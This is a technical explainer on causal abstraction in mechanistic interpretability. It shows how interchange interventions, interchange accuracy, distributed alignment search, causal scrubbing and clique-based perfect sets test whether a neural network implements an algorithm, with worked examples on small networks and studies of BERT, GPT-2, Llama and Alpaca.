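# Approximate causal abstraction and when a neural network counts as implementing an algorithm

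## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Scientists have applied it to weather patterns, brains and batteries. In AI, researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by its internal parts. The detailed model is the network, which may have billions of adjustable numbers, and the simple model is an algorithm that fits on a page. When the algorithm correctly describes the network by the theory's standard, researchers say that the network implements the algorithm.

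*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has a network's weights already knows every low-level causal fact about it. Those facts alone give little grasp of the principles behind the network's behaviour. Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Early answers required only some mapping between the states of the system and the states of the computation, which many critics found too weak. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds the causal requirement that changes made inside the system must have the effects that the corresponding changes would have inside the computation.

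### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each a list of numbers called activations. To compute each activation, the network multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights and adds up the results. It then often applies a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward.

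*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains its method with networks that add three digits. One of these networks has a single middle layer of three units. Given the digits x, y and z, the first unit computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third copies z. The output is a weighted sum of the three units with weights 0, 1 and 0, so it equals the value of the second unit. On the input (1, 2, 3), the middle layer holds 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

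A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and mechanisms, which are functions that determine the value of one variable from the values of others. An intervention overrides a mechanism by setting its variable to a chosen value, regardless of the variables it normally depends on, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. A neural network fits this description directly, with activations as variables and weighted sums as mechanisms. An algorithm can also be written as a causal model. For example, one way to add three numbers is to add x and y, then add z to the result. This algorithm has inputs x, y and z, intermediate variables S1 = x + y and W = z, and output S2 = S1 + W. On the input (1, 2, 3), setting S1 to 9 changes the output from 6 to 12.

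### The addition example

Geiger and colleagues used an interchange intervention to test whether a network that adds correctly also adds in this order. The experimenter runs the model on one input, called the source, and records the value of one internal part. The experimenter then runs the model on a second input, called the base, with that part set to the recorded value.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, S1 is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. With S1 set to its source value, the algorithm adds 9 to the base's own third digit and gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Suppose now that some location L1 in the network plays the part of S1. Then the network, while it processes (1, 2, 3) with the activity at L1 taken from its run on (4, 5, 6), must also output 12. In general the hypothesis requires, for every base b and every source s,

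$$A_{S1 \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L1 \leftarrow s}(b)$$

where A is the output of the algorithm, N is the output of the network, and the subscript names the part that takes its value from the source. W needs the same test at a second location, L2. With W taken from the source, the base (1, 2, 3) should give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. With digits from 0 to 9 there are a thousand inputs and so a million ordered pairs for each variable, few enough to try them all.

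The first unit of the three-unit network holds x + y, which makes it the natural candidate for L1, but it fails the intervention test. Changing that unit from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6 because the unit's output weight is zero. If the output weights are instead 1, 0 and 1, the output is the sum of the first and third units, and the same intervention gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm requires. Both versions of the network add correctly on all thousand inputs, but only the second uses the first unit's value of x + y to compute its output.

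### Alignment maps and the interchange score

A claim that a network implements an algorithm always depends on an alignment map, a rule that assigns a group of activations to each variable of the algorithm and translates the group's values into values of that variable. The map leaves out activations that have no counterpart in the algorithm.

A variable in the algorithm can correspond to several units, unlike in the addition example, where each variable has its own unit. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a hand-built network that takes four binary inputs and determines whether the first two and the last two have the same relation, either equal or unequal. The matching algorithm has a variable B1, which is 1 when the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and a variable B2, which does the same for the last two. In the network, two neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Both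 neurons are zero when x1 and x2 are equal, and exactly one is positive when they are unequal. The alignment map assigns this pair of neurons to B1 and translates equal activations as 1 and unequal activations as 0. It ignores the network's next layer.

A researcher finds the translation for an algorithm's intermediate variable by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. For each input, the researcher pairs the network's activity at the chosen location with the variable's value. If two inputs produce the same activity but different values, no consistent translation exists, and the claim that the network implements the algorithm fails for that choice of location.

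An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network under a given map when two routes always lead to the same result. On one route the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome. On the other, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the algorithm. In symbols, for every input x and every intervention i that the map covers,

$$\tau(N_{i}(x)) = A_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

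where τ stands for the translation. This is the form of causal abstraction that most work on neural networks starts from. Interchange interventions test it with activity that the network really produces on some input, so that a failure does not merely reflect values that never occur at that location.

The definition is all or nothing. For trained networks, researchers therefore usually report interchange accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output. For one variable V at one location L, and a set of n inputs,

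$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\tau(N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they do not. Geiger and colleagues (2025) give a more general definition that replaces the plain average with an average under a chosen probability distribution over interventions. The score therefore depends on the network, the algorithm, the map and how the test cases are drawn.

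A location can score above zero even if it has no effect on the output. In the three-unit network whose first unit has no effect, interchange accuracy for S1 at that unit is 6.7 percent. Changing the unit never alters the output, and in 6.7 percent of pairs the base and the source have the same x + y, so the algorithm predicts no change either. It therefore matters how many of the tests are effective interventions, which are those that should change the output according to the algorithm (Geiger and colleagues called them "impactful" in 2021). The unit scores zero when only effective interventions are counted.

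### Why correct outputs are not enough

When base and source are the same input, an interchange intervention changes nothing, and interchange accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy. Ordinary testing therefore covers n of the n² cases in the formula. The two adding networks agree on those n cases and differ on the rest. The Stanford AI Lab points out in a post explaining the method that a model can have perfect accuracy and still be unsystematic with respect to the algorithm its users hope it follows, which matters once its inputs differ from those in the test.

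The same gap appears in large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At least two algorithms produce the right answer, February. One counts around a circle of twelve months. The other adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The circular algorithm had seemed likely because earlier work had found that the model represents months in a circle.

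To decide between the two, the researchers took part of the model's activity on a month question, around the eighteenth layer, and moved it into a run on a plain sum of the form "a+b=". If the model counted around a circle, the moved activity would contain only the answer, such as the second month. If it used ordinary addition, the activity would contain the sum, 14. Across the month questions, the model output the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting errors in which the output was exactly 100 too high (114 for 14). It never output a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. This is good evidence for ordinary addition that the model's answers to month questions alone could not have provided, though the match is far from perfect.

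### Why reading information out is not enough

An older way to study the inside of a network is to train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts some quantity from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but not that the network uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can also hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

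Geiger and colleagues built the three-unit adding network to show that a probe can recover information from a unit that has no influence on the output. The first and third units have no such influence, but probes recover x + y from the first and z from the third without error. The 2021 paper also compared probes with interventions on BERT, a Google language model that the researchers had trained to judge how the meaning of one sentence bears on the meaning of another. Probes recovered the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined, but changing the relation through interventions changed the output as predicted at only a small number of locations.

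Within one network, probes can recover a variable accurately from activations that don't affect the output, and much less accurately from activations that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies an image model trained to count objects. The model splits an image into patches and carries a vector of activations for each. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contain objects recover the count with over 90 percent accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from another image doesn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes do much worse, but moving the activations of a single object from an image with two objects into an image with one changes the answer from 1 to 2.

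Part of the trouble is that a probe's direction in activation space is chosen for how well it recovers a variable, whether or not it affects the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the birth years of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. They fitted an ordinary least-squares probe, then changed the activations along the probe's direction from one person's value to another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed too. The probe recovered the year better than any other direction in the comparison, but intervening on it left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A direction chosen for its effect on the output reduced the error to 6.4, although it was much worse at recovering the year.

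Standard statistics explains this. Along each principal direction of the activity, least squares sets the weight to the activity's covariance with the target divided by its variance. Where the activity hardly varies, dividing by the tiny variance means that even a slight chance correlation produces a very large weight. A penalty on large weights corrects most of this, and a probe with a well-chosen penalty reached an error of 7.1. Probes can therefore help find directions that matter, but Emneby and colleagues had to run interventions to choose the penalty.

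### Distributed alignment search

Researchers first chose where to run interchange interventions by trial and error. They picked a unit or a group of units, ran the interventions, recorded the score and moved on to the next candidate. The Stanford AI Lab post calls the number of possible alignments astronomically large. For this search, researchers also assumed that each variable has its own separate group of neurons, but trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

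*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how that assumption misleads. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false). Its middle layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so the neurons H1 and H2 each carry a mixture of both. The output is H1 + H2 − 1.8, and a positive result means true. The network gives the right answer for all four input pairs.

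If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), then under an algorithm with one variable for each input, taking the first variable from the source should make the output true. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and H1 is 0.60 on the source. Putting that value into the base run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means false, so the algorithm seems to fail. But each input is encoded along a direction that combines both neurons. If the researcher first rotates the layer back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Replacing the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is about 0.08, which means true.

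Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a variable, a layer, and a number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy. A matrix R, whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors, picks out the candidate directions. If the layer holds the vector h_b on the base and h_s on the source, the intervention puts in their place

$$h = h_b + R\,(R^{\top} h_s - R^{\top} h_b)$$

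The intervention takes the source's values along the chosen directions and keeps the base's values along all the others. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm gives the output that the network should then produce. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction also used to train networks, adjusts R until the network's outputs after the intervention match these predictions as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. This procedure produced the direction that reduced the birth-year error to 6.4.

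In 2023, Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search (DAS) on a small network they had trained on a version of the pairs task, which asks whether objects w and x are equal exactly when y and z are. In the first layer, the best map DAS found for an algorithm with one variable for each equality reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00. A search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron map closest to DAS's map reached 0.73. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparisons in the last step stayed near 0.50, about chance, in every layer. The interventions distinguished these algorithms even though they all produce the correct outputs.

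A variable can be mislabelled even when its match with the network is perfect. The researchers also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second search inside the same directions split them almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, which showed that the network was storing the words rather than a judgement about entailment. In the network for the pairs task, the same check failed to break the equality variable down into the identity of the first object, which supports the claim that this network does compute equality.

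Because DAS searches, it may find structure that is not there. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the pairs task at chance. The score did not rise in small networks, but it did in networks whose middle layers were orders of magnitude larger than their 16-number input, since a large random network offers more directions to choose from. Replacing the rotations with completely unrestricted maps makes it possible to fit any algorithm to practically any network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, even with linear maps, matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful account of a network but does not guarantee one.

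### When the match is partial

The small network for the pairs task is a favourable case. Geiger and colleagues consider perfect matches unlikely for networks that solve complex practical tasks, and researchers more typically have to interpret figures like the 60 percent for Llama's month sums.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the difficulty with a network that behaves just as the algorithm for the pairs task requires, except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. Strictly speaking, the network implements a slightly different algorithm that includes this exception. Yet the simpler algorithm may explain more, and the exception counts as a mistake only if we judge the network against that algorithm.

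A researcher could also keep the simple algorithm and say on which inputs it holds. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) systematically divide the inputs into a region where the interpretation works and one where it does not. This is more informative than a single score, but if researchers choose the inputs because the algorithm fits them, the fit on those inputs may not be a discovery. Philosophers of science have made a similar complaint about laws that hold only "other things being equal". This raises the question of what to say about a network that matches an algorithm on some interventions and not on others, and how much such a match would tell us about the network.

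## What an interchange score below 100 percent shows

A reader cannot tell from a network's interchange accuracy alone which interventions failed, or how many of the successful ones would also have succeeded on an irrelevant part of the network. In a very small network, researchers can check both by hand.

### A network that scores 81.25 percent

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false). Its middle layer has two units:

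$$H_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The network outputs H1 + H2 − 1, and a positive result means true. It is correct on all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm copies the first input into a variable V1 and the second into V2, and outputs true when both are true. The alignment map pairs V1 with H1 and V2 with H2.

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 32 interventions on the two variables. The network's output differs from the algorithm's in six of them, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25 percent. For example, when the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), setting V1 to its source value makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs true. In the network, H1 is then 0.45 and H2 is 0.5, so the output is −0.05, which means false. On the ordinary input (true, true), the network passes the threshold only because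 each unit also picks up 0.05 from the other unit's input.

In the other five failures too, the algorithm predicts true and the network outputs false. The network outputs false after every intervention whose base and source differ. It still scores 81.25 percent because false is usually the right prediction for AND.

However, the failures are narrow. In four of the six, the output is exactly 0, and in the other two it is −0.05. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on the intervention shown above, with the algorithm's prediction as the target. No weight changed by more than about 0.05, and interchange accuracy rose to 100 percent. So the original network was close to one that implements the algorithm, even though it failed every test that required it to combine two true values from different inputs.

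Geiger and colleagues argue that the higher the score, the more justified researchers are in reasoning about the algorithm instead of the network. That is reasonable when all else is equal, but how far a score of 81.25 percent justifies this depends on what a bad explanation would have scored.

### Interventions that should change nothing

Only eight of the 32 interventions change the algorithm's output. The other 24 leave it the same as for the base input, so a location with no influence on the network's output would pass all 24 and score 75 percent. The network scores only about six points higher.

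In general, let e be the share of interventions that are effective, v the success rate on those, and u the success rate on the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = e\,v + (1-e)\,u$$

If the network answers ordinary inputs correctly, a location with no causal role has v = 0 and u = 1, and scores 1 − e. If a variable has two equally common values and determines the output by itself, base and source share a value half of the time, so an irrelevant location scores 50 percent. In the addition example of the previous section, an irrelevant location scored only 6.7 percent. A score of 70 percent would be far above what an irrelevant location scores for addition, but below what one scores for AND.

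Researchers can deal with this by reporting v separately, as Geiger and colleagues did for BERT in 2021. For the AND network, v is 50 percent, because the four interventions that should turn true into false succeed and the four that should turn false into true fail.

Discarding the remaining interventions would be a mistake, however. Suppose a location holds the network's final answer, so changing it replaces the base's answer with the source's. This location represents neither V1 nor V2. The table compares it with the other cases, using the same 32 interventions.

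| What the intervention changes | All 32 | 8 effective | Other 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A location with no causal role | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| A location that holds the final answer | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The original network's units | 81.25% | 50% | 92% |
| The same units after one training step | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The location with the final answer scores higher than the original network's units on effective interventions alone. But it also changes outputs that should have stayed the same, as the last column shows. Together, the two rates distinguish cases that the overall score does not.

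Some variables are also easy to match whatever the network does internally. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Interventions on the variable that holds the algorithm's output barely distinguished the three versions, scoring 0.995, 0.985 and 0.995. Interventions on an intermediate variable that suppresses the repeated name distinguished them better.

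### Reading a score against a floor and a ceiling

Large models' mistakes on ordinary inputs also limit the score. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts. It was right 85 percent of the time. An algorithm that is always right can hardly match the model much more often than that, although Wu and colleagues note that an intervention sometimes puts the model in a better state than it started in.

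The researchers compared four algorithms. The one that checks the price against the lower bound had a best score of 0.90, and the one that checks it against both bounds reached 0.86. The other two store the midpoint of the range and the range itself, and their best scores were 0.70 and 0.72. To find a floor, the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones, which gave about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and about 0.60 for the other two, whose interventions change the answer less often. The algorithm that stores the range is therefore 12 points above its floor and 13 below the model's own accuracy. The one that checks both bounds is 36 points above its floor and level with that accuracy.

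Wu and colleagues interpreted two similar scores in the same study differently. They rejected the algorithm that stores the range, which scored 0.72. But when the algorithm with two bounds scored 0.71 on a thousand inputs that Alpaca got wrong, they took this as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism on those inputs too. Their reasons were that Alpaca's ordinary accuracy on those inputs was zero by construction, and that the high scores fell in much the same places in the network. Both interpretations are defensible, but each depends on more than the score.

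### Which interventions to test

Both the floor and the score depend on which inputs the researcher draws. For interventions on V1 in the AND network, the network matches the algorithm in all eight cases if every base has a false second input. This perfect score is weak evidence because none of those eight interventions should change the output. When the second input is true in every base, the network matches in five of eight cases, or 62.5 percent.

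*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in a trained network. The experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified copy that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each trial, every kept unit had a fixed chance of taking its value from a second image, and the trial succeeded if both networks then named the same digit. The copy scored 0.990 when that chance was one in ten and 0.689 when it was one in two. Swapping a tenth of the units probably leaves the digit unchanged more often than swapping half, so some of the difference may again come from trials in which the swap did not change the answer.

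Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Even with interchange interventions, the researcher decides which inputs to use and how often to pair them.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related method that derives the sampling rule from the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a network checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are then equivalent for that part, and its activity on one should work equally well on the other. Whenever the procedure needs an activation, it picks an input uniformly at random from those in the dataset that are equivalent at that point under the hypothesis. It repeats this for every earlier step. Parts that are unimportant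 under the hypothesis take their activity from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the procedure should preserve the network's average performance.

Causal scrubbing can detect when a hypothesis credits irrelevant locations, even though it only makes swaps that should not hurt the network's performance if the hypothesis is right. In the adding network whose output depends only on its second unit, a hypothesis that credits the first and third units would label the second unimportant. Causal scrubbing would then fill the second unit from a random input, and the network would output a random sum. The result holds only for the dataset the researcher chooses.

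### How close is close enough

To define an approximate match, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ask the researcher for a similarity measure Sim, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S that combines the results into one number. The algorithm is an approximate abstraction of the network if that number is above a cutoff η:

$$\mathrm{S}_{i \sim P}\left[\mathrm{Sim}\left(\tau(N_i),\, A_{\tau(i)}\right)\right] > \eta$$

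N_i and A_τ(i) are the states of the network and the algorithm after matching interventions, and τ translates between them as before. Interchange accuracy is the special case where similarity is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average.

The same match can look very different depending on how error is measured. Geiger and colleagues consider an algorithm that adds only multiples of ten as an approximation to ordinary addition. For 17 + 25, the exact sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the algorithm rounds first and gets 10 + 20 = 30. If all pairs of final digits are equally likely, the two results agree in 55 percent of cases and differ by 10 in the rest, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10. An earlier definition of approximate abstraction, by Beckers and colleagues, uses the largest error, which reflects rare but serious failures that an average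 would dilute.

The definition does not set the cutoff η, and recent papers mostly use round numbers. Pîslar and colleagues report results at 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 without arguing for any of them, because they aim to show how much an algorithm can cover at each level. Asiaee uses 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The main advance in this work is Asiaee's statistical method, which gives bounds on the true score that remain valid even if the researcher keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. Asiaee states that a reliable estimate of the score does not establish that the algorithm captures the right causal structure.

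The choice of threshold can change the conclusion. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of a circuit, meaning the smallest set of components whose interchange success rate exceeds a threshold. It compares five versions of GPT-2 that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. At a threshold of 0.90, each model needs two attention heads (components that move information between words) to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. At 0.95, some need two and others need three. In one model, the count at 0.95 rose from two to three and then returned to two during the second half of training.

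Small samples can also lead researchers to accept false claims. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts, as researchers commonly do, they accepted claims that missed the threshold by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16 percent of the time. They propose stating the claim and its threshold before testing, then testing until the evidence meets a preset error rate. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true success rate and the threshold, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. Setting the threshold in advance protects against moving it after seeing the results, but gives no reason to prefer 0.90 to 0.95. That choice would have to depend on what the researcher wants to use the algorithm for and how much harm an error would do.

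### Roughly true everywhere or exactly true somewhere

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add three numbers. The model learned to do this perfectly, but no algorithm that stores a single number or a partial sum fully matched its middle layers. They ask whether an algorithm for which 70 percent of interventions succeed is a mostly correct account of the network or a completely misleading one.

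An interchange score of 70 percent can result from very different patterns of failure. Suppose there are a thousand inputs, and an intervention succeeds exactly when base and source both belong to a certain group. Because each intervention involves two inputs, the group must have about 840 members to produce that score. If the 30 percent of failures instead fall at random over all pairs, the largest group of inputs with no failures among them has only about fifteen members. A location that does nothing also scores 70 percent if the algorithm says that only 30 percent of interventions should change the output.

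A researcher with a partial match can weaken the original claim in two ways. They can say that the algorithm is approximately right across all the inputs and report a score for how closely it matches. Or they can claim a perfect match on only the inputs where every intervention succeeds, as early work on interchange interventions did by searching for the largest such set. Pîslar and colleagues consider that search too rigid, because a single failed intervention breaks the match.

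For the AND network, the approximate claim has a score of 81.25 percent, while the exact claim can hold for at most two of the four inputs. One such pair is (true, true) and (false, false), where some interventions should change the output and do. Another is (true, false) and (false, false), but for that pair the algorithm outputs false under every intervention, so a network that always outputs false would also pass.

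## Selecting the inputs on which the algorithm fits

The first researchers to run interchange interventions on a language model reported the size of the largest set of inputs on which every intervention succeeded, rather than an average score. A perfect score on that set is not by itself evidence that the network implements the algorithm, because the search discards every input that would lower the score. The evidence is the set's size and which inputs it contains, and judging either requires knowing what the same search would find in a network that does not implement the algorithm.

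### From pairs of inputs to a perfect set

The researcher chooses an algorithm, an alignment map and a list of inputs, and treats each input as a point. For each pair of inputs, the researcher runs an intervention with one as the base and the other as the source, then swaps their roles. If the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction both times, the researcher draws a line between the two points. When the algorithm has several intermediate variables, the interventions must succeed for all of them.

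A clique is a set of points in which every two are joined by a line. If the network also answers each input in the clique correctly without intervention, then every interchange intervention with its base and source in the clique succeeds. The network then implements the algorithm perfectly on that set, as far as interchange interventions can show.

In the AND network from the previous section, for instance, a line connects (false, false) to each of the other three inputs, but no line connects any two of those three, so the network's perfect sets contain at most two inputs.

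For n inputs, the method requires n² interventions for each variable at each location. Finding the largest clique is NP-complete, so for large graphs researchers use faster methods that may miss it. The reported perfect set may therefore not be the largest.

### Entailment and negation in BERT

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) applied this method to BERT. Each of their 2,678 examples is a pair of sentences that differ in one noun, which is more specific in one sentence than in the other. The network must decide whether the first sentence entails the second. For example, "the children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment, because children who are not holding plants cannot be holding flowers. Of the examples,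 1,202 contain "not" and 1,476 do not.

After training on ordinary sentence pairs, BERT ignored the "not" and was right on 94.4 percent of the examples without negation but only 2.2 percent of those with it. After further training on some of the negated examples, it reached 90 percent on negated examples with different nouns, which suggested that it had learned a general rule. The simplest such rule is an algorithm that stores the relation between the two nouns in a variable and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". Under this algorithm, replacing the variable's value with the value from another example should flip the answer if the two examples have different relations and leave it unchanged if they have the same one.

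The researchers considered 36 locations in BERT, one for each of its twelve layers at each of three positions in the text. Testing every pair of examples at all of them would have taken almost 300 million interventions, so they ran a random sample at each location and chose the location whose graph showed the most clustering, the third layer at the second sentence's noun. They then ran about 7 million interventions there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

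The search found separate perfect sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, a total of 245, or 9 percent of the data. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT at least partially embeds a theory of entailment and negation. They pointed out that the largest set uses only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the data, which a random selection of 98 examples would be very unlikely to do.

The narrow vocabulary shows that the set is not random, but it is also consistent with a location that stores information about particular words rather than the general relation between them. The researchers later used distributed alignment search and found such a location in a BERT model trained on the same kind of task.

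Geiger and colleagues also required a perfect set to contain both relations. In a set with only one relation, no intervention should change the output, and the result would be vacuous. Each noun substitution produced two examples, one in each direction, so each relation has 1,339 examples, half of the data. If BERT answered all the examples of one relation correctly, a location with no effect on the output would yield a perfect set of 1,339, more than thirteen times as large as the one the researchers reported.

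The requirement excludes such locations, but a set can meet it with few effective pairs. If m of the 98 examples have one relation and the rest have the other, then m(98 − m) of the 4,753 pairs are effective. That number is 2,401 if the set is evenly split, but only 97 if a single example differs from the rest. The researchers reported, however, that each of their four sets contained many pairs for which the intervention changed BERT's answer.

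### A larger set in a harder task

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on sentences with more complicated logic, such as "every baker eats no bread". The task was to determine whether such a sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT was right on 88 percent of the test examples, compared with 46 percent for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word.

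The proposed algorithm compares matching parts of the two sentences, such as their subjects or their verbs, and combines the results step by step. Geiger and colleagues tested one intermediate variable at a time, each at dozens of locations in BERT. They report 154 sets of interventions, each of which took a little over an hour. They drew 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, which makes a million ordered pairs. Leaving out wrong answers separates failures of the interpretation from failures at the task, but it also selects inputs before the first intervention.

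The researchers got their best result for a variable that records the relation between the objects of the two sentences, including any adjectives. They found a perfect set of 383 examples for it at one location in BERT's fourth layer. BERT's largest sets for the other variables had between 55 and 214 examples, and the LSTM's largest sets had between 4 and 25.

Geiger and colleagues then tested 22 rival algorithms that differ slightly in which words contribute to the variable. The original uses the object noun and its adjective from each sentence, four words in total. The table shows some of the results.

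| Words that contribute to the variable | Largest perfect set |
|---|---|
| The original four | 383 |
| The four and the first sentence's subject noun | 372 |
| The four and the first sentence's verb | 356 |
| The four without the first sentence's object noun | 338 |
| The four without either adjective | 88 |

None of the rivals did better than the original, which the researchers took as further support for it. The comparison is good evidence that the adjectives matter, but much weaker evidence against including the subject noun, because that difference is only 11 examples out of 1,000 and another sample might reverse the order. Ten of the 22 rivals had perfect sets of more than 300 examples. Two algorithms that differ only in whether they use a particular word make the same predictions wherever that word has no effect, so a large set chosen to fit one can easily fit the other.

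The researchers required each set to contain at least one effective pair, arguing that this guarantees that the network uses the variable. This is true for the two inputs in that pair, but a set of 383 inputs contains 73,153 pairs, and the set's size alone does not show how many of the others are effective.

### How large a set chance can produce

Even if the successes have no pattern at all, some group of inputs will happen to have no failures among them. Suppose there are n inputs and each pair is joined with probability p, independently of the others. A particular set of k inputs contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, all of which must be joined. The expected number of perfect sets of size k is therefore

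$$E_k = \binom{n}{k}\,p^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

where the first factor counts the ways to choose k inputs out of n. The largest perfect set has about the size at which this number falls below one.

With 1,000 inputs and p = 0.5, the formula gives about 17 perfect sets of 15 inputs and 0.03 of 16. With p = 0.9, it gives 2.4 sets of 69 and 0.02 of 70. IRIDIA's *DIMACS benchmark set*, a collection of graphs for testing clique-finding programs, includes one random graph of 1,000 points for each of these probabilities. The largest known cliques in them have 15 and 68 points, which agrees with the formula.

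A line joins two inputs only if the interventions succeed in both directions, so p is not the interchange score. If each intervention succeeds independently 90 percent of the time, 81 percent of the pairs are joined, and the largest perfect set has about 40 inputs.

Geiger and colleagues made this calculation for their 2020 experiment with p = 0.5, which gives each pair an even chance of being joined. The expected number of perfect sets of any given size above 20 was less than one in a hundred million, so their set of 98 is far too large to have arisen by chance at that p. But the result depends heavily on p. If 92 percent of the pairs were joined at random, a set of 98 among 2,678 examples would be unremarkable. The set of 383 among 1,000 is less likely to be due to chance, since random joining would produce it only if about 99 percent of the pairs were joined.

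Relaxing the rule slightly also lets chance produce much larger sets. Li and colleagues accept a set if 98 percent of its pairs are joined, so that a few failures do not break up an otherwise good set. This is sensible for a trained network, whose activity is never perfectly regular. But among 1,000 inputs joined at random with p = 0.9, it raises the set size that chance produces from about 69 to about 118.

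The size also depends on how the failures are arranged. If 90 percent of the pairs among 1,000 inputs are joined, Turán's theorem in graph theory (1941) guarantees a perfect set of at least 10 inputs. The worst case is close to ten groups of 100 inputs, with two inputs joined only if they come from different groups. A perfect set can then have at most one input from each group. At the other extreme, nearly all the joined pairs lie within a single perfect set, which then has 948 inputs.

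### Why random joining is a weak comparison

If a perfect set is larger than chance would produce, the successes have a pattern, but the algorithm may not be the reason for it. Inputs that have something in common tend to succeed or fail together, so a network's successes and failures are almost never random, even when the algorithm is wrong.

The simplest example is again a location that does nothing. If the algorithm's variable has two equally common values, half of the inputs form a perfect set. As the table shows, this set is far larger than joining the same share of pairs at random would produce.

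| Pattern among 1,000 inputs | Share of pairs joined | Largest perfect set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 15 |
| A location that does nothing, two equally common values | 50% | 500 |
| Random | 90% | 68 or 69 |
| Ten groups, joined only across groups | 90% | 10 |
| Nearly all joined pairs in one set | 90% | 948 |

In the 2021 experiment, the relation between the objects has four possible values, so at least 250 of any 1,000 examples must share the same value. Without the rule about effective pairs, a location that does nothing would therefore score at least 250, which is much closer to 383 than the 15 that coin flips would give. The rule makes the result meaningful, and the LSTM's tiny sets show that a network doesn't satisfy it easily.

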